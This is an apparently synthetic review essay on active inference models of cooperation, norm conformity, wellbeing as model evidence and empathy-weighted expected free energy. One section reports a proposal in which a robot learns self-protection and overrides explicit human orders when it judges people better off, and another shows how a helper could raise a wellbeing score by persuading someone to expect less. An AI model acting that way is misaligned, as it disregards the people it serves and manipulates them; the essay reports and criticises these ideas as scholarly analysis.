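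Kaufmann and colleagues put two agents on a circle of 60 cells. Each has one private target and one it shares with its partner. The agents do not know where they are and have to work it out from a one-bit chemical sensor. Agent A's sensor is good (0.99 on a scale from 0.01 to 0.99) and agent B's is very poor (0.05). Each can see exactly how far away the other is and how it moves, and each knows the other's goals. In some conditions B also has theory of mind (set at 0.20, with A's at 0), meaning that it uses A's movements to work out its own position.

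They ran four conditions 180 times each:

| | Private goals count (γ = 0) | Only the shared goal counts (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| B ignores A's movements | Both agents choose either target about equally often; B is slow | The group does better, but B is slower than when it learns from A at γ = 0 |
| B learns from A's movements | B is faster, but the group does no better | Both B and the group do better |

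One run from the best condition shows how the agents help each other. Agent A worked out its position between steps 25 and 50 and went to the shared target. Agent B wandered until about step 150, when it made sense of A's behaviour, became surer of its own position and began to move towards the target too.

The improvement in the group's performance is less informative than it looks, because removing private goals was almost bound to raise the score. Kaufmann and colleagues score the group by how closely the agents gather around the shared food source, so an agent that reaches its private target lowers the score even if that target suits it well. They stress that cooperation emerges from the agents themselves and not from incentives imposed on them, but they set γ by hand and tried only 0 and 1. They admit that the rule may seem artificial and suggest that agents in a later model could learn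 or evolve γ.

### A partner with other needs

No value of γ makes A pursue something because B needs it. Suppose B's private target is the only source of a food that B needs to survive. At γ = 1, A and B both head for the shared target. The rule also removes the private goal from A's picture of B, so A no longer expects B to want the food. At γ = 0, A takes B's goal into account, but only to predict where B will go. A's own desires still consist of the shared target and A's private one.

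Raising γ makes A give up a private goal for the shared target. This can look generous, but A would do it even if B gained nothing.

The maze leader fails a similar test. If the red button gave the follower an electric shock, the leader would signal "red" as clearly as before. It has beliefs about where the follower is and which joint goal they are pursuing, but it scores only its own outcomes as positive, neutral or negative. The shock would matter to the leader only if it made the follower less likely to come. Maisto and colleagues leave competitive and mixed-motive tasks to future research, so their simulations don't include a case like this.

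A designer could fix this by redefining success so that the leader wins only if both agents press red and neither gets hurt. The leader would then avoid the shock because the designer had put the follower's safety into the goal, but any other goal would have coordinated the agents just as well. Coordination still matters to people who care. Two nurses turning a patient in bed have to agree on direction and timing, and even a devoted nurse may hurt the patient by lifting too early.

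### Why people meet other people's expectations

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that norms can spare agents from having to find shared goals themselves, but they did not simulate this. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) ask why people follow norms even when nobody will reward or punish them. For example, people suppress a cough in a quiet hallway or wait until a lecture ends to go to the toilet. They call the motive a "sense of should", a felt obligation to do what others expect.

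Their argument starts with the body's energy budget, of which the human brain uses about 20%:

1. The brain regulates the body by predicting what will happen.
2. Prediction errors cost energy, partly because the brain has to learn from them.
3. Brains avoid such costs in advance where they can.
4. If I do something that others do not expect, their reactions become harder for me to predict.
5. So I save energy by doing what they expect.

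Theriault and colleagues suggest that people experience this as anxiety at the thought of violating an expectation. In their account, people do not always conform. Someone with energy to spare can gain by exploring, which sometimes means breaking norms to see what happens.

Theriault and colleagues distinguish the sense of should from two other motives that can produce the same behaviour. A person who cares about reputation conforms to win approval or avoid blame. A person with a moral obligation, in this account, acts on a value of their own even when it goes against what others expect, for instance by telling a painful truth. Theriault and colleagues regard reputation-seeking and the sense of should as ultimately self-interested, since both help people manage the demands of their social surroundings.

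In *The epistemic value of conformity*, a commentary on this account, Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) call the motive intrinsically fragile. This reason for keeping a promise would disappear if everyone reacted to broken promises in exactly the same way, because breaking one would then make nobody harder to predict. Many people would still feel that they ought to keep the promise.

People also need some way to know what others expect. Modelling the expectations of everyone nearby would take too much work, and at a red light at 4 a.m. there may be nobody nearby. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, propose that people read the answer from their surroundings. A red light is what they call a deontic cue, a sign of what one should do. It changes the probability of each policy π directly:

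P(π|o) ∝ P(o|π) exp(−G(π))

The factor on the right is the ordinary preference for policies with low expected free energy. P(o|π) is the probability of the cue o given the policy. Suppose that for a driver who wants to get home, crossing has an expected free energy of 1 and waiting has 2. Without the cue, the driver crosses with probability 0.73. If the driver sees a red light and has learned that it is 20 times as probable when people wait as when they cross, the probability of crossing falls to 0.12.

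Cues become stronger through repeated behaviour, much as a path across a park gets clearer as more people use it. Constant and colleagues model this by counting. The probability of a cue at a given place is its count divided by the total for all cues there. If a cue has nine of the ten counts, one more count for a different cue lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.82. If it has 900 of 1,000, the same addition lowers it only from 0.900 to 0.899, so well-established customs are hard for one person to change.

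The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Constant and colleagues call their model purely theoretical and say that experiments will have to show whether such cues explain conformity. They apply it to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse very unequal offers, while chimpanzees tend to accept whatever they are offered. Constant and colleagues suggest that people rely on what they have learned from others about fairness, but a simpler explanation may be that mean offers make people angry.

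### When the custom is cruel

In a school class where everyone expects everyone else to ignore a new pupil, a classmate who thinks of sitting next to the newcomer can't tell how the others would react, and feels anxious about it. Ignoring the newcomer keeps the class predictable. With the numbers from the traffic light example, this shared expectation would lower the probability that a classmate talks to the newcomer from 0.73 to 0.12. If the custom is old, a single act of kindness would hardly weaken it.

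Defenders of these accounts can accept all of this. Theriault and colleagues write that the expectations people meet can include expectations to hurt others. In *Our brains use morality to save energy*, a later article for a general audience, Theriault-Brown accepts that the same energy-saving process can lead to violence as well as bravery. In *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, Colombo (2013) draws a similar conclusion from a related account, in which agents learn norms through general-purpose learning systems. If evolution shaped those systems rather than the particular norms people learn, people can learn to follow immoral norms too.

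The newcomer has expectations too, and a classmate with a sense of should might feel some pressure to meet them. But on the predictability account, that pressure depends on how much trouble the newcomer's reactions could cause the classmate. Someone who has no friends, and whom nobody has to deal with, can cause very little. The account therefore predicts the least consideration for the people who are easiest to ignore, who are often those who most need help.

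If the class expected its members to welcome newcomers, the same motive would make the classmate friendly, and nobody watching could tell it from concern. Observers can tell the two apart when the custom is cruel, because a classmate who sits next to the newcomer while the whole class stares is acting against the sense of should. Theriault and colleagues would attribute this to moral obligation, which their account does not try to explain.

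## Measuring another agent's wellbeing by how well its expectations are met

A classmate who decides to help the ignored newcomer needs some idea of how the newcomer is doing. Agents that only predict others or share their expectations have no measure of this. Da Costa and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on aligned agents, propose measuring an agent's wellbeing by the extent to which the world turns out as its generative model expects.

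### Wellbeing as log evidence

The definition is

wellbeing(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

where d is the data the agent has at time t and P is the agent's own generative model. Harm is therefore the same quantity as surprise. Its unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. In practice, variational free energy stands in for harm.

This definition of wellbeing makes sense only if the agent's model contains what the agent wants as well as what it predicts. If the model contained only predictions, seeing a wet pavement, which has a surprise of 0.89, would give the agent a wellbeing of −0.89 even if it didn't mind rain. Da Costa and colleagues hold that the model does contain what the agent wants, because in active inference it describes how things should go from the agent's point of view.

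They likewise define being aligned with someone as being probable under that person's model. An assistant that completes tasks as its user intended is probable under the user's model of helpful behaviour, and one that does something unexpected or harmful is not. But Da Costa and colleagues point out that a rock lying still also does what everyone expects, and it isn't helpful.

To act on another agent's behalf, a helpful agent needs to know how the other is doing. Da Costa and colleagues call an agent empathetic if it has beliefs about others' mental states. Such an agent can estimate how well another is doing by working out how probable the other agent's observations are under that agent's own model.

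They argue that expected free energy makes such an agent both curious about others and cautious. A curious assistant might ask what a request means before starting work. It would also be cautious, because the risk term penalizes outcomes that its preferences give a low probability. An outcome with a preferred probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats, and one with a preferred probability of 0.0001 has a surprise of 9.2 nats.

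However, these preferences are the agent's own, and an agent can be careful around others for its own ends, as a burglar is when he tries not to wake the household. Da Costa and colleagues therefore suggest that the designer must also direct the agent's actions towards what the other agent prefers.

### Asimov's laws as preferences

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov used the laws to explore how simple ethical rules fail, and Da Costa and colleagues do not offer them as a practical solution.

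For the First Law, they take the robot's expected free energy and remove every outcome except harm to one person. Writing h for that harm and a for the robot's action gives

G(a) = KL[Q(h|a) ‖ P(h|C)] + E[−ln P(o|h)]

Q(h|a) is the robot's forecast of how much harm the person will suffer. The designer sets the robot's preference, P(h|C), so that low harm is more probable than high harm, for example by making the probability fall exponentially as harm increases. Risk is now the gap between the forecast and the preference, and ambiguity is high when the robot could learn little from its observations about how the person is doing.

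Both terms can have side effects. Suppose the designer gives serious harm a preferred probability of 0.05, and the robot can always tell whether it has happened. A plan that rules out serious harm scores about 0.05, while one that leaves a 5% chance of it matches the preference exactly and scores 0, so the robot prefers the second plan. Lowering the preferred probability to 0.0001 shrinks the problem, but the robot would still rather leave one chance in 10,000 than none. The ambiguity term favours plans that keep the person where the robot can check on them. If someone would be equally safe at home or out for a walk, the robot would prefer them to stay at home near its sensors.

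Because the robot relies on the person's own model, it plans only as far ahead as it thinks the person does. With a smoker who never thinks beyond next year, it would ignore a cancer that might develop in thirty years. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to ease when a robot serves several people, since the robot would then use the longest planning horizon among them. This would help the smoker only if someone else in the group planned decades ahead.

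To cover several people, they replace h with a list of harms, one for each person. The simplest version gives everyone the same preference distribution and multiplies the probabilities. They call the choice of distribution a complex ethical and societal question and leave it open.

Comparing people's scores is also difficult because log evidence depends on how finely each person divides up the world. Suppose two people eat equally well. One thinks of every dinner as "dinner", while the other distinguishes ten dishes and considers each equally likely. Each dinner then has an extra surprise of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the second diner, so the robot would count that diner as worse off. Da Costa and colleagues say that the robot has to choose carefully how finely it represents the other person, and propose that it pick the most accurate and least complex model. The robot might then learn how many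 dishes the diner distinguishes, but distinguishing more dishes wouldn't make the diner worse off.

Da Costa and colleagues put the other outcomes back into the robot's objective with flat preferences, so that it starts out favoring none of them, and let it learn preferences that help it prevent harm. The robot learns obedience and self-protection this way, without a separate formula for either. People who give an order expect the robot to follow it, so disobedience surprises them, which counts as harm. The robot learns to protect itself because it can't help anyone if it is broken.

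Obedience is then only a means of preventing harm. Da Costa and colleagues say such a robot would do what made people better off, even if those people didn't know it and had explicitly ordered otherwise. They suggest limiting what robots can do until the robots understand well enough what is good for people. They also consider extending the First Law from humans to all agents.

All of this is theory. Da Costa and colleagues call their account of alignment "necessarily conceptual" because it requires agents that can represent others with different models, and nobody has built these yet. They also say that people are a long way from implementing the laws beyond toy examples. In their revised paper, they cite AXIOM, a program that learned to play arcade games within 10,000 steps, as evidence that parts of their wider approach work, but those games don't require estimating another agent's wellbeing.

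### Alignment without understanding

Agents can also be aligned without modelling each other. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of gut bacteria, which generally live in harmony with their host but presumably have no theory of mind. They therefore ask what kinds of interaction let every member of a group do well, and look for the answer in free-energy equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Free-energy equilibria generalize this idea to agents with limited rationality.

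Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) introduced the concept of free-energy equilibrium in *Free-Energy Equilibria*. They propose to study cooperation by comparing these equilibria with what happens when agents minimize their free energy jointly. The two can differ. In simulated games by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the group's expected free energy was not necessarily at its minimum. A class that ignores a newcomer could also be in equilibrium, if no pupil gains by being the only one to talk to the newcomer and the newcomer cannot change the situation alone.

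Da Costa and colleagues also cite simulations suggesting that populations may come to share one model and one set of preferences, possibly over evolutionary time. Each agent's goal would then be the group's goal, but the conflict would be gone only because the agents no longer differed.

### Earlier work on the definition

Da Costa and colleagues call their definition of wellbeing "fairly established" and cite four papers for it, but those papers support a looser connection between wellbeing and prediction.

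Smith, Varshney and colleagues (2022) come closest to proposing this measure in *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework*, where they suggest that people who successfully minimize free energy tend to have higher wellbeing. But they consider it "likely oversimplified" to equate wellbeing with low variational free energy, which they call neither necessary nor sufficient for people to report that their lives are going well. For example, believing that one is worthless may sometimes best explain one's experiences, in which case the belief lowers free energy. They also say that nobody had tested whether successful minimization goes with high wellbeing.

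*Resilience as the Ability to Maintain Well-Being* (Waugh and Sali, 2023) defines wellbeing as a positive appraisal of one's life, goals and relationships, and measures it by self-report. In its model, resilient people keep a stable belief that their lives are going well and update their beliefs about particular situations more readily. *The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being* (Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein, 2021) proposes that good and bad feelings depend on how prediction errors change over time. *Playfulness and the meaningful life* (Kiverstein and Miller, 2023) develops the same idea without committing to a particular account of flourishing.

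Da Costa and colleagues cite *Variational free energy, individual fitness, and population dynamics under acute stress* (Ueltzhöffer, Da Costa and Friston, 2021) as empirical support. They say that equations based on this measure of harm reproduce known patterns in biological groups under harm, and they describe the support as post hoc. At most, this suggests that free energy tracks how well organisms cope with threats, but it leaves open whether free energy also tracks how well a person's life is going.

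### Low expectations

Suppose Ruth expects food on 90% of days but gets it on only 50%. Her average wellbeing per day is

0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1 = −1.20

Tom has been hungry for years. He expects food on 10% of days and gets it on 10%, so his average is

0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.33

Tom counts as better off than Ruth, although he eats a fifth as often as she does. He also gets the same score as someone who expects food on 90% of days and gets it on 90%.

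A helper who relied on the score would make things worse. Bringing Tom food on 90% of days would lower his score to −2.08 until he got used to eating, while taking away the little food he has would raise it to −0.11. Philosophers call the general problem adaptive preferences, where people who have gone without something for a long time may stop expecting or even wanting it.

### What the body expects

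A defender of the definition can reply that Tom's habits are the wrong expectations to use. His body still needs food, and in active inference a body's needs are expectations too. Hartwig, Bhat and Peters (2022), in *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences*, give the example of a fish, which has evolved to prefer being in water and would have high free energy on land. Kiverstein and Miller include warmth, food, security and social attachment among the things an organism must seek in order to meet its expectations.

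If everyone's body expects food with probability 0.99, Ruth scores −2.31 and Tom −4.15, which ranks them correctly. An extra day with food adds 4.6 nats for either of them, whatever they are used to.

But Tom's model contains both kinds of expectation, and the definition uses the evidence for the whole model. Adding the two scores gives Ruth −3.51 and Tom −4.47. This still ranks them correctly, but only because the bodily expectation is strong enough. If the body expected food with a probability of 0.9, they would tie, and at any lower probability Tom would score higher.

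Adding the scores also assumes that Tom's body never learns from his experience. If his model learned that his blood sugar falls on days without food, it would predict the fall, and his hunger would surprise him as little as his empty plate. The reply therefore works only if some expectations stay the same however often they go unmet.

One option is to keep preferences separate from predictions, as many simulations do and as Hyland, who co-wrote the paper on aligned agents, recommends in an online comment. Tom could then predict hunger accurately and still prefer food. But the score would no longer be the evidence for the model Tom uses to predict the world. Separating the two would also undercut Da Costa and colleagues' claim that an agent can learn how to be aligned with someone simply by learning that person's model of the world, because a helper who learned only Tom's predictions would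 learn that he expects to go hungry but not that he prefers food.

The defender would also have to explain where the preferred probabilities come from. If the preferred probability of having food is 0.9 instead of 0.99, a day with food is worth 2.2 nats instead of 4.6. This difference could determine whether a helper with limited money buys food or painkillers. Physiologists might be able to estimate the probabilities from how quickly people fall ill or die at different levels of nutrition, but the estimates would reflect what people need to survive, and many people who survive are still miserable.

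Needs beyond survival are harder to fix in advance. Smith and colleagues note that some people believe they must be rich to be happy, and that some value self-sacrifice above their own safety. People learn such expectations. A measure that leaves them out misses much of what people care about, but one that includes them as they stand has the same problem with someone who has learned to expect no friends as it had with Tom. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* (2026) treats the ability to revise what counts as viable as part of health. On that view, a healthy person's needs can't all stay fixed.

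### Changing what someone expects

A helper can raise Ruth's score without feeding her. If the helper persuades her to expect food on only half the days, her score rises from −1.20 to −0.69. To achieve the same rise with food, the helper would have to feed her on 73% of days. Persuasion might well be easier, and under the First Law formula both reduce harm equally.

Hartwig and colleagues, who link stress to the gap between goals and attainable states, simulate an agent that lowers its standards in a similar way. The agent chooses between a job too demanding for its skills and one that is repetitive and boring. It rates jobs on a scale of stimulation from −15 to 15 and most prefers 0. The demanding job offers 2 or 3, and the boring one between −10 and −3. At first, the agent has a sharp preference for 0 and chooses the demanding job. But it can flatten its preferences, for a penalty, so that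 levels far from 0 become more acceptable. Once the variance of its preferences passes about 15, it chooses the boring job, and its risk is lowest at a variance of about 60.

Whether the agent flattens its preferences depends on its tendency to habituate, which Hartwig and colleagues represent as a prior probability. When that probability is above about 0.04, flattening them gives the lower total score. In another simulation, an agent that wants as much social acceptance as possible settles for less in the same way. Because Hartwig and colleagues chose both examples to make the agent's decision change, the simulations show that free energy minimization can produce resignation but not how often it does. The researchers suggest that the same process can lead people to accept poverty and low social status, but that these people give up their deepest preferences in doing so.

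Lowering one's expectations is not always bad. Hartwig and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants took a social stress test on five consecutive days. In some participants, the stress hormone cortisol rose steeply on the first day and hardly at all afterwards. They had higher self-esteem and were less likely to be depressed than those whose cortisol kept rising, although confident people may simply find it easier to get used to the test. A person who loses the use of their legs may also do well to replace the goal of running a marathon with a different one.

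A designer could stop the helper from manipulating Ruth by scoring her wellbeing against the expectations she had before the helper intervened. Persuading her to expect less would then not improve her score. But this would not help Tom, whose expectations had already fallen. It would also penalize a therapist who helped a lonely patient make friends, because friendship would be improbable under the patient's earlier expectations.

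### Welcome surprises

If a patient gives recovery a probability of 0.01 and then recovers, the recovery has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Under Da Costa and colleagues' definition, the recovery counts as a serious harm, at least until the patient comes to expect being well.

Smith and colleagues report that, in experiments where people learn which choices bring rewards, an unexpected reward raises their happiness more than an expected one. This conflicts with measuring wellbeing by how well expectations are met. However, people in such experiments are also happier when the chances of a reward stay stable than when they change unpredictably.

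Separating preferences from predictions, as Hyland recommends, removes the absurd result. If the patient's preferences give recovery a probability of 0.99, recovering has a surprise of only 0.01. But the score is then the same whether the patient expected to recover or had given up hope, so it can't explain why the unexpected recovery feels better.

People also look for surprises. Kiverstein and Miller observe that in play, people and other animals create small amounts of uncertainty and then resolve it. They argue that playful people seek activities at the edge of their abilities, which improves their skills and relationships. A helper that tried to keep everyone's surprise low would have to discourage play, unless it looked far enough ahead to count these benefits.

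Smith and colleagues describe another conflict, in which someone who values hard work comes home exhausted. The body's low energy may produce high free energy, while the same exhaustion confirms the person's belief that they work hard. Combining these into a single score requires weighing the exhaustion against the person's satisfaction, and the definition weighs them only by how improbable each feeling is.

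In Kiverstein and Miller's account, people feel good when they reduce prediction errors faster than they expected, which can explain both the pleasure of play and the joy of an unexpected recovery. But this feeling reflects improvement, and someone who is improving may still be badly off. A starving person who gets an unexpected meal could feel better than someone who has never missed one. A doctor trying to maximize this feeling could give every patient too gloomy a prognosis, so that those who recovered would be more pleased.

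## Giving weight to another agent's expected free energy

Even an agent with a perfect measure of someone's wellbeing has no reason to improve it unless that measure affects how the agent scores its own plans. Albarracin and colleagues, in the paper on empathy that they posted in February 2026 and revised in August, bring the other agent into the score through a weighted average:

G_social(a) = (1 − λ) G_self(a) + λ G_other(a)

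G_self(a) is the agent's own expected free energy if it takes action a, and G_other(a) is its estimate of the other agent's expected free energy for the same action. The empathy weight, λ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent considers only itself, at 1 it considers only the other, and at 0.5 it counts both equally. The designer chooses λ, and it stays fixed however the other agent behaves.

A separate theory of mind module predicts what the other agent will do, so a designer can improve the predictions without making the agent kinder, or raise λ in an agent that predicts badly.

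### One decision, worked through

Albarracin and colleagues apply the rule to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

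The agent makes each decision in four steps:

1. It estimates q, the probability that its partner will cooperate in this round. Because the players move at the same time, q can depend on earlier rounds but not on the move the agent is about to make.
2. For each of its own two actions, it works out the average payoff it would get and the average payoff its partner would get.
3. It blends the two averages using λ.
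4. It turns the blended scores into probabilities with a softmax and picks an action.

With q = 0.9 and a precision of 4, the numbers are:

| Agent's action | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Blend at λ = 0.3 | Blend at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Defect | 4.6 | 0.1 | 3.25 | 2.35 |
| Probability of cooperating | | | 17% | 92% |

A modest increase in λ turns an agent that usually defects into one that nearly always cooperates, partly because the precision is high. At a precision of 1, the same increase would raise the cooperation rate from 40% to 65%.

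### How much empathy cooperation takes

The same calculation works for any q. The agent earns 3q on average if it cooperates and 4q + 1 if it defects, so cooperating costs it q + 1. Its partner gets 5 − 2q if the agent cooperates and 1 − q if it defects, so cooperating gives the partner 4 − q. Weighting the gain by λ and the cost by 1 − λ gives the advantage of cooperating:

λ(4 − q) − (1 − λ)(q + 1) = 5λ − q − 1

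With precision γ, the probability of cooperating is then

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp[−γ(5λ − q − 1)])

The agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when λ = (1 + q)/5, which is 0.2 if it is sure its partner will defect and 0.4 if it is sure its partner will cooperate. So it needs less empathy to cooperate with a partner it expects to defect than with one it expects to cooperate. At λ = 0.3 and a precision of 4, it would cooperate 88% of the time if it were sure its partner would defect, and 12% of the time if it were sure its partner would cooperate.

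This odd result comes from the payoffs. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 and gives the defector 4, while an agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and gives only 3. Cooperating therefore raises the total payoff more when the partner defects, so an agent that cares about totals has more reason to help a defector. Albarracin and colleagues' model of a partner has the same feature. In their revised analysis, the partner cooperates with probability 0.881 if the agent cooperates and 0.998 if the agent defects, which are the values the formula gives for a partner with λ = 0.5 and a precision of 4.

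Different payoffs can remove the effect. Albarracin and colleagues also try a version of the game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Whatever the partner does, cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the advantage of cooperating is 3λ − 1, which doesn't depend on q.

People usually respond to defectors in the opposite way, as did the agent in Moutoussis and colleagues' trust game, whose preferences depended on what kind of partner it had. Under the weighted rule, an agent looking one round ahead has no such reason to hold back, but it may hold back if it plans several rounds ahead and expects its partner to reciprocate.

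### What the program counts as free energy

In Albarracin and colleagues' program, "expected free energy" is expected payoff with its sign reversed. The agent has a preference vector, C, but the program takes both players' scores from the payoff table instead.

The shortcut makes no difference in a single round of this game. If the designer sets the preferred probability of each outcome in proportion to exp(payoff), the standard score equals the negative expected payoff, plus a constant, minus the entropy of the agent's forecast. The agent is unsure only about its partner's move, and this uncertainty is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. The constant and the entropy therefore cancel out when the two actions are compared.

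The entropy terms would not cancel if one action made the outcome more certain than another. This is why a helper using the standard score would rate securing warmth for a friend and tossing a coin for it as equally good. If the helper treated the friend's log preferences as payoffs and left out the entropy, the guarantee would score 0.223 and the coin toss 0.916, where lower is better, and the helper would rightly choose the guarantee. This shortcut avoids a fault in the standard score, but it also makes the rule look much like an ordinary weighted sum of utilities.

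Both players in the game also use the same payoff table, so there is no question of whether one player's unit is worth as much as the other's. That question would arise if agents had their own preference distributions. Suppose an agent prefers a cold room by 0.99 to 0.01 and shares it with the friend who prefers warmth by 0.8 to 0.2. Heating the room worsens the agent's score by 4.6 nats and improves the friend's by 1.4, so the agent turns the heating on only if λ is above 0.77. If the agent had the mild preference and the friend the sharp one, the threshold would be 0.23. An agent with the same λ can therefore look generous or selfish depending on how sharp the designer made each party's preferences.

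### The formula as first printed

The February version of the paper printed the other-regarding part of the score differently:

λ E[G_other(aⱼ)]

Here aⱼ is the partner's action, and E averages over the actions the partner might take. The term does not contain the agent's own action, a, so it has the same value whether the agent cooperates or defects and does not affect the choice between them.

An agent that followed this formula would not care about its partner at any value of λ. Its actions would differ in score only through (1 − λ)G_self, so raising λ would only make it pursue its own interests less consistently. With q = 0.9 and a precision of 4, it would cooperate 2% of the time at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, where the paper describes the agent as purely altruistic, it would cooperate 50% of the time.

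The February version nevertheless reported pairs that cooperated in almost every round, which the printed formula could not have produced. Its mathematical analysis of when cooperation begins also used the partner's payoff from both players' moves, as the rule requires. The mistake was therefore probably in how the paper described the program. In the revision, Albarracin and colleagues corrected the term so that it depends on the agent's action:

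G_other(a) = −E[partner's payoff if the agent does a]

The revision also changed the score for agents that plan ahead. Such an agent considers every sequence of its own moves over the next few rounds and adds up the blended scores along each one. The revision no longer divides this total by the number of rounds, as the February version did. For a plan of three rounds, that division has the same effect on choices as cutting the precision from 4 to about 1.3. With the division, an agent that looked further ahead would also choose more randomly, and an experimenter couldn't tell which change had affected its behaviour.

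### Two weights instead of one

A designer might want to set concern for oneself and concern for others separately, since a person can care a great deal about both. The score would then be

w_self G_self(a) + w_other G_other(a)

If both weights are positive, this is the original rule multiplied by their sum, with

λ = w_other / (w_self + w_other)

Multiplying every score by the same number changes only the precision. An agent with weights of 1 and 1 and a precision of 4 behaves exactly like one with λ = 0.5 and a precision of 8. In the example above, it would cooperate 99% of the time instead of 92%, because it ranks the two actions in the same order but picks the better one more reliably. So someone who cares deeply about themselves and others differs from someone who cares little about either only in how consistently they choose.

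Negative weights allow for agents that no value of λ between 0 and 1 can describe. An agent with a negative weight on its partner's score is spiteful, because it counts the partner's losses as gains. An agent with a negative weight on its own score is self-abnegating and prefers outcomes that are bad for itself.

The prisoner's dilemma is poorly suited to detecting spite, however, because defecting both benefits the agent and hurts its partner. With q = 0.9, the advantage of cooperating is −1.9 for a purely self-interested agent and −2.38 for a spiteful one with weights of 0.6 and −0.4. Both almost always defect, and Albarracin and colleagues found practically no difference between them in simulation. An experimenter could separate the two with a game in which a player can pay to destroy some of the other's money, which only the spiteful agent would do.

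For larger groups, Albarracin and colleagues suggest dividing λ equally among the others, so that each gets a weight of λ/(N − 1) in a group of N. They have not tested this. Each person therefore counts for less as the group grows. With λ = 0.5 and one companion, the agent would accept a loss of 1 to give the companion a benefit of more than 1. With ten companions, it would accept the same loss to help one of them only if the benefit were greater than 10. Someone in serious trouble would be less likely to get help from this agent in a crowd, even if nobody else was willing to help.

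### Estimating how much the partner cares

The agent gets q from the weighted guesses it keeps about its partner, each of which includes a value for the partner's own empathy weight, λⱼ. Under each guess, the probability that the partner cooperates is a logistic function of

γⱼ [bias + reciprocity × (recent history) + (5λⱼ − p − 1)]

where γⱼ is the partner's precision and p is the partner's estimate of how likely the agent is to cooperate. The last part is the advantage of cooperating from earlier, this time seen from the partner's side.

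Suppose the agent is learning λⱼ and considers only two values, 0.3 and 0.5, with the bias and reciprocity set to zero and the precision set to 4. A partner who is sure that the agent will cooperate then cooperates with probability 0.12 if λⱼ = 0.3 and 0.88 if λⱼ = 0.5. If the agent initially considers both values equally likely, the probability it assigns to λⱼ = 0.5 rises to 0.88 after the partner cooperates once and to 0.98 after the partner cooperates twice.

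The agent decides how far to rely on its guesses by measuring how concentrated the weights are and converting this into a reliability, r, between 0 and 1. Its prediction is r times the average of the guesses plus (1 − r) times the fallback prediction it makes without them. If the guesses average a 0.9 chance of cooperation, the fallback gives 0.1 and r is 0.25, the agent predicts a 0.3 chance.

Finally, Albarracin and colleagues add a bonus for learning about the partner, including its λⱼ. The agent subtracts from each action's score the information it expects to gain from the partner's response, measured by how far the agent's weights would move on average. This is the information gain part of expected free energy, applied to another agent's character. It can affect the choice only if one action would prompt a more informative response than the other.

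With the two guesses above, the agent can expect to learn more about its partner by cooperating. After the first round, the agent's record consists of a single move, so the partner may expect it to make the same move again. If the partner comes to expect cooperation, its probability of cooperating is 0.12 under one guess and 0.88 under the other, and the agent's expected information gain is 0.33 nats. If the partner comes to expect defection, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.998, and the expected gain is only 0.04 nats. The bonus would lead an otherwise indifferent agent to cooperate with probability 0.76.

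For an agent trying to tell λⱼ = 0.1 from λⱼ = 0.3, the numbers are exactly reversed, and the same bonus would lead it to defect. Curiosity about how kind a partner is can thus make an agent treat that partner worse. Albarracin and colleagues say they have yet to isolate how much the bonus affects behaviour. The bonus also has a fixed size, so in an agent with two separate weights, doubling both would halve the bonus's relative influence.

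The agent's own λ stays the same whatever it learns about λⱼ. Even if it becomes certain that its partner doesn't care about it at all, it gives the partner's payoff the same weight as before. Albarracin and colleagues call an adjustable λ a natural next step, which they have not yet implemented.

### Robots that make way

Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues had earlier built robots that do respond to how considerate the others are. Their paper, *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (2024), used their method to control autonomous mobile robots in a range of situations. According to Albarracin and colleagues, the agent simulates another agent's perspective using a model with the same structure as its own, and it can choose actions that lower the other's expected free energy. They add that the implementation relied on social-force models, which represent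 moving agents as if their destinations pulled them and obstacles pushed them away.

Compared with an agent controlled by standard active inference, Matsumura and colleagues' empathic agent shortened the other agent's journey by 13.7% and widened the gap between them by 25.8% when the two met, while its own journey became 8.2% longer. If the two journeys would otherwise have been equally long, the pair travelled less in total. In that case, under Albarracin and colleagues' rule, an agent that counted only distance would lengthen its own journey this much to shorten the other's at any λ above 0.37.

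These figures show that the method makes an active inference agent more considerate, to its own disadvantage, but not that the agent has to model the other agent to behave this way. A robot with a fixed penalty for getting close to others might also take a longer route and leave more room.

The empathic agent also behaved more socially among altruistic agents and less socially among selfish ones. Neither a fixed penalty nor a fixed λ, which favours the defector in the prisoner's dilemma, would obviously produce this behaviour. Adjusting to other agents in this way would make the agent harder to exploit.

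The same team, at the Japanese company Hitachi, uses related methods in *e-person Architecture and Framework for Human-AI Co-adventure Relationship* (Esaki, Matsumura and colleagues, 2025). In one application, four robots approach a crossing from different directions at the same time, and each plans its path by inferring how the others see its movements. In another, two players decide whether to contribute resources to a common pool and whether to penalize each other. The agent combines its own expected free energy with the other player's into a "social emotional value" and chooses actions that bring this value to neutral.

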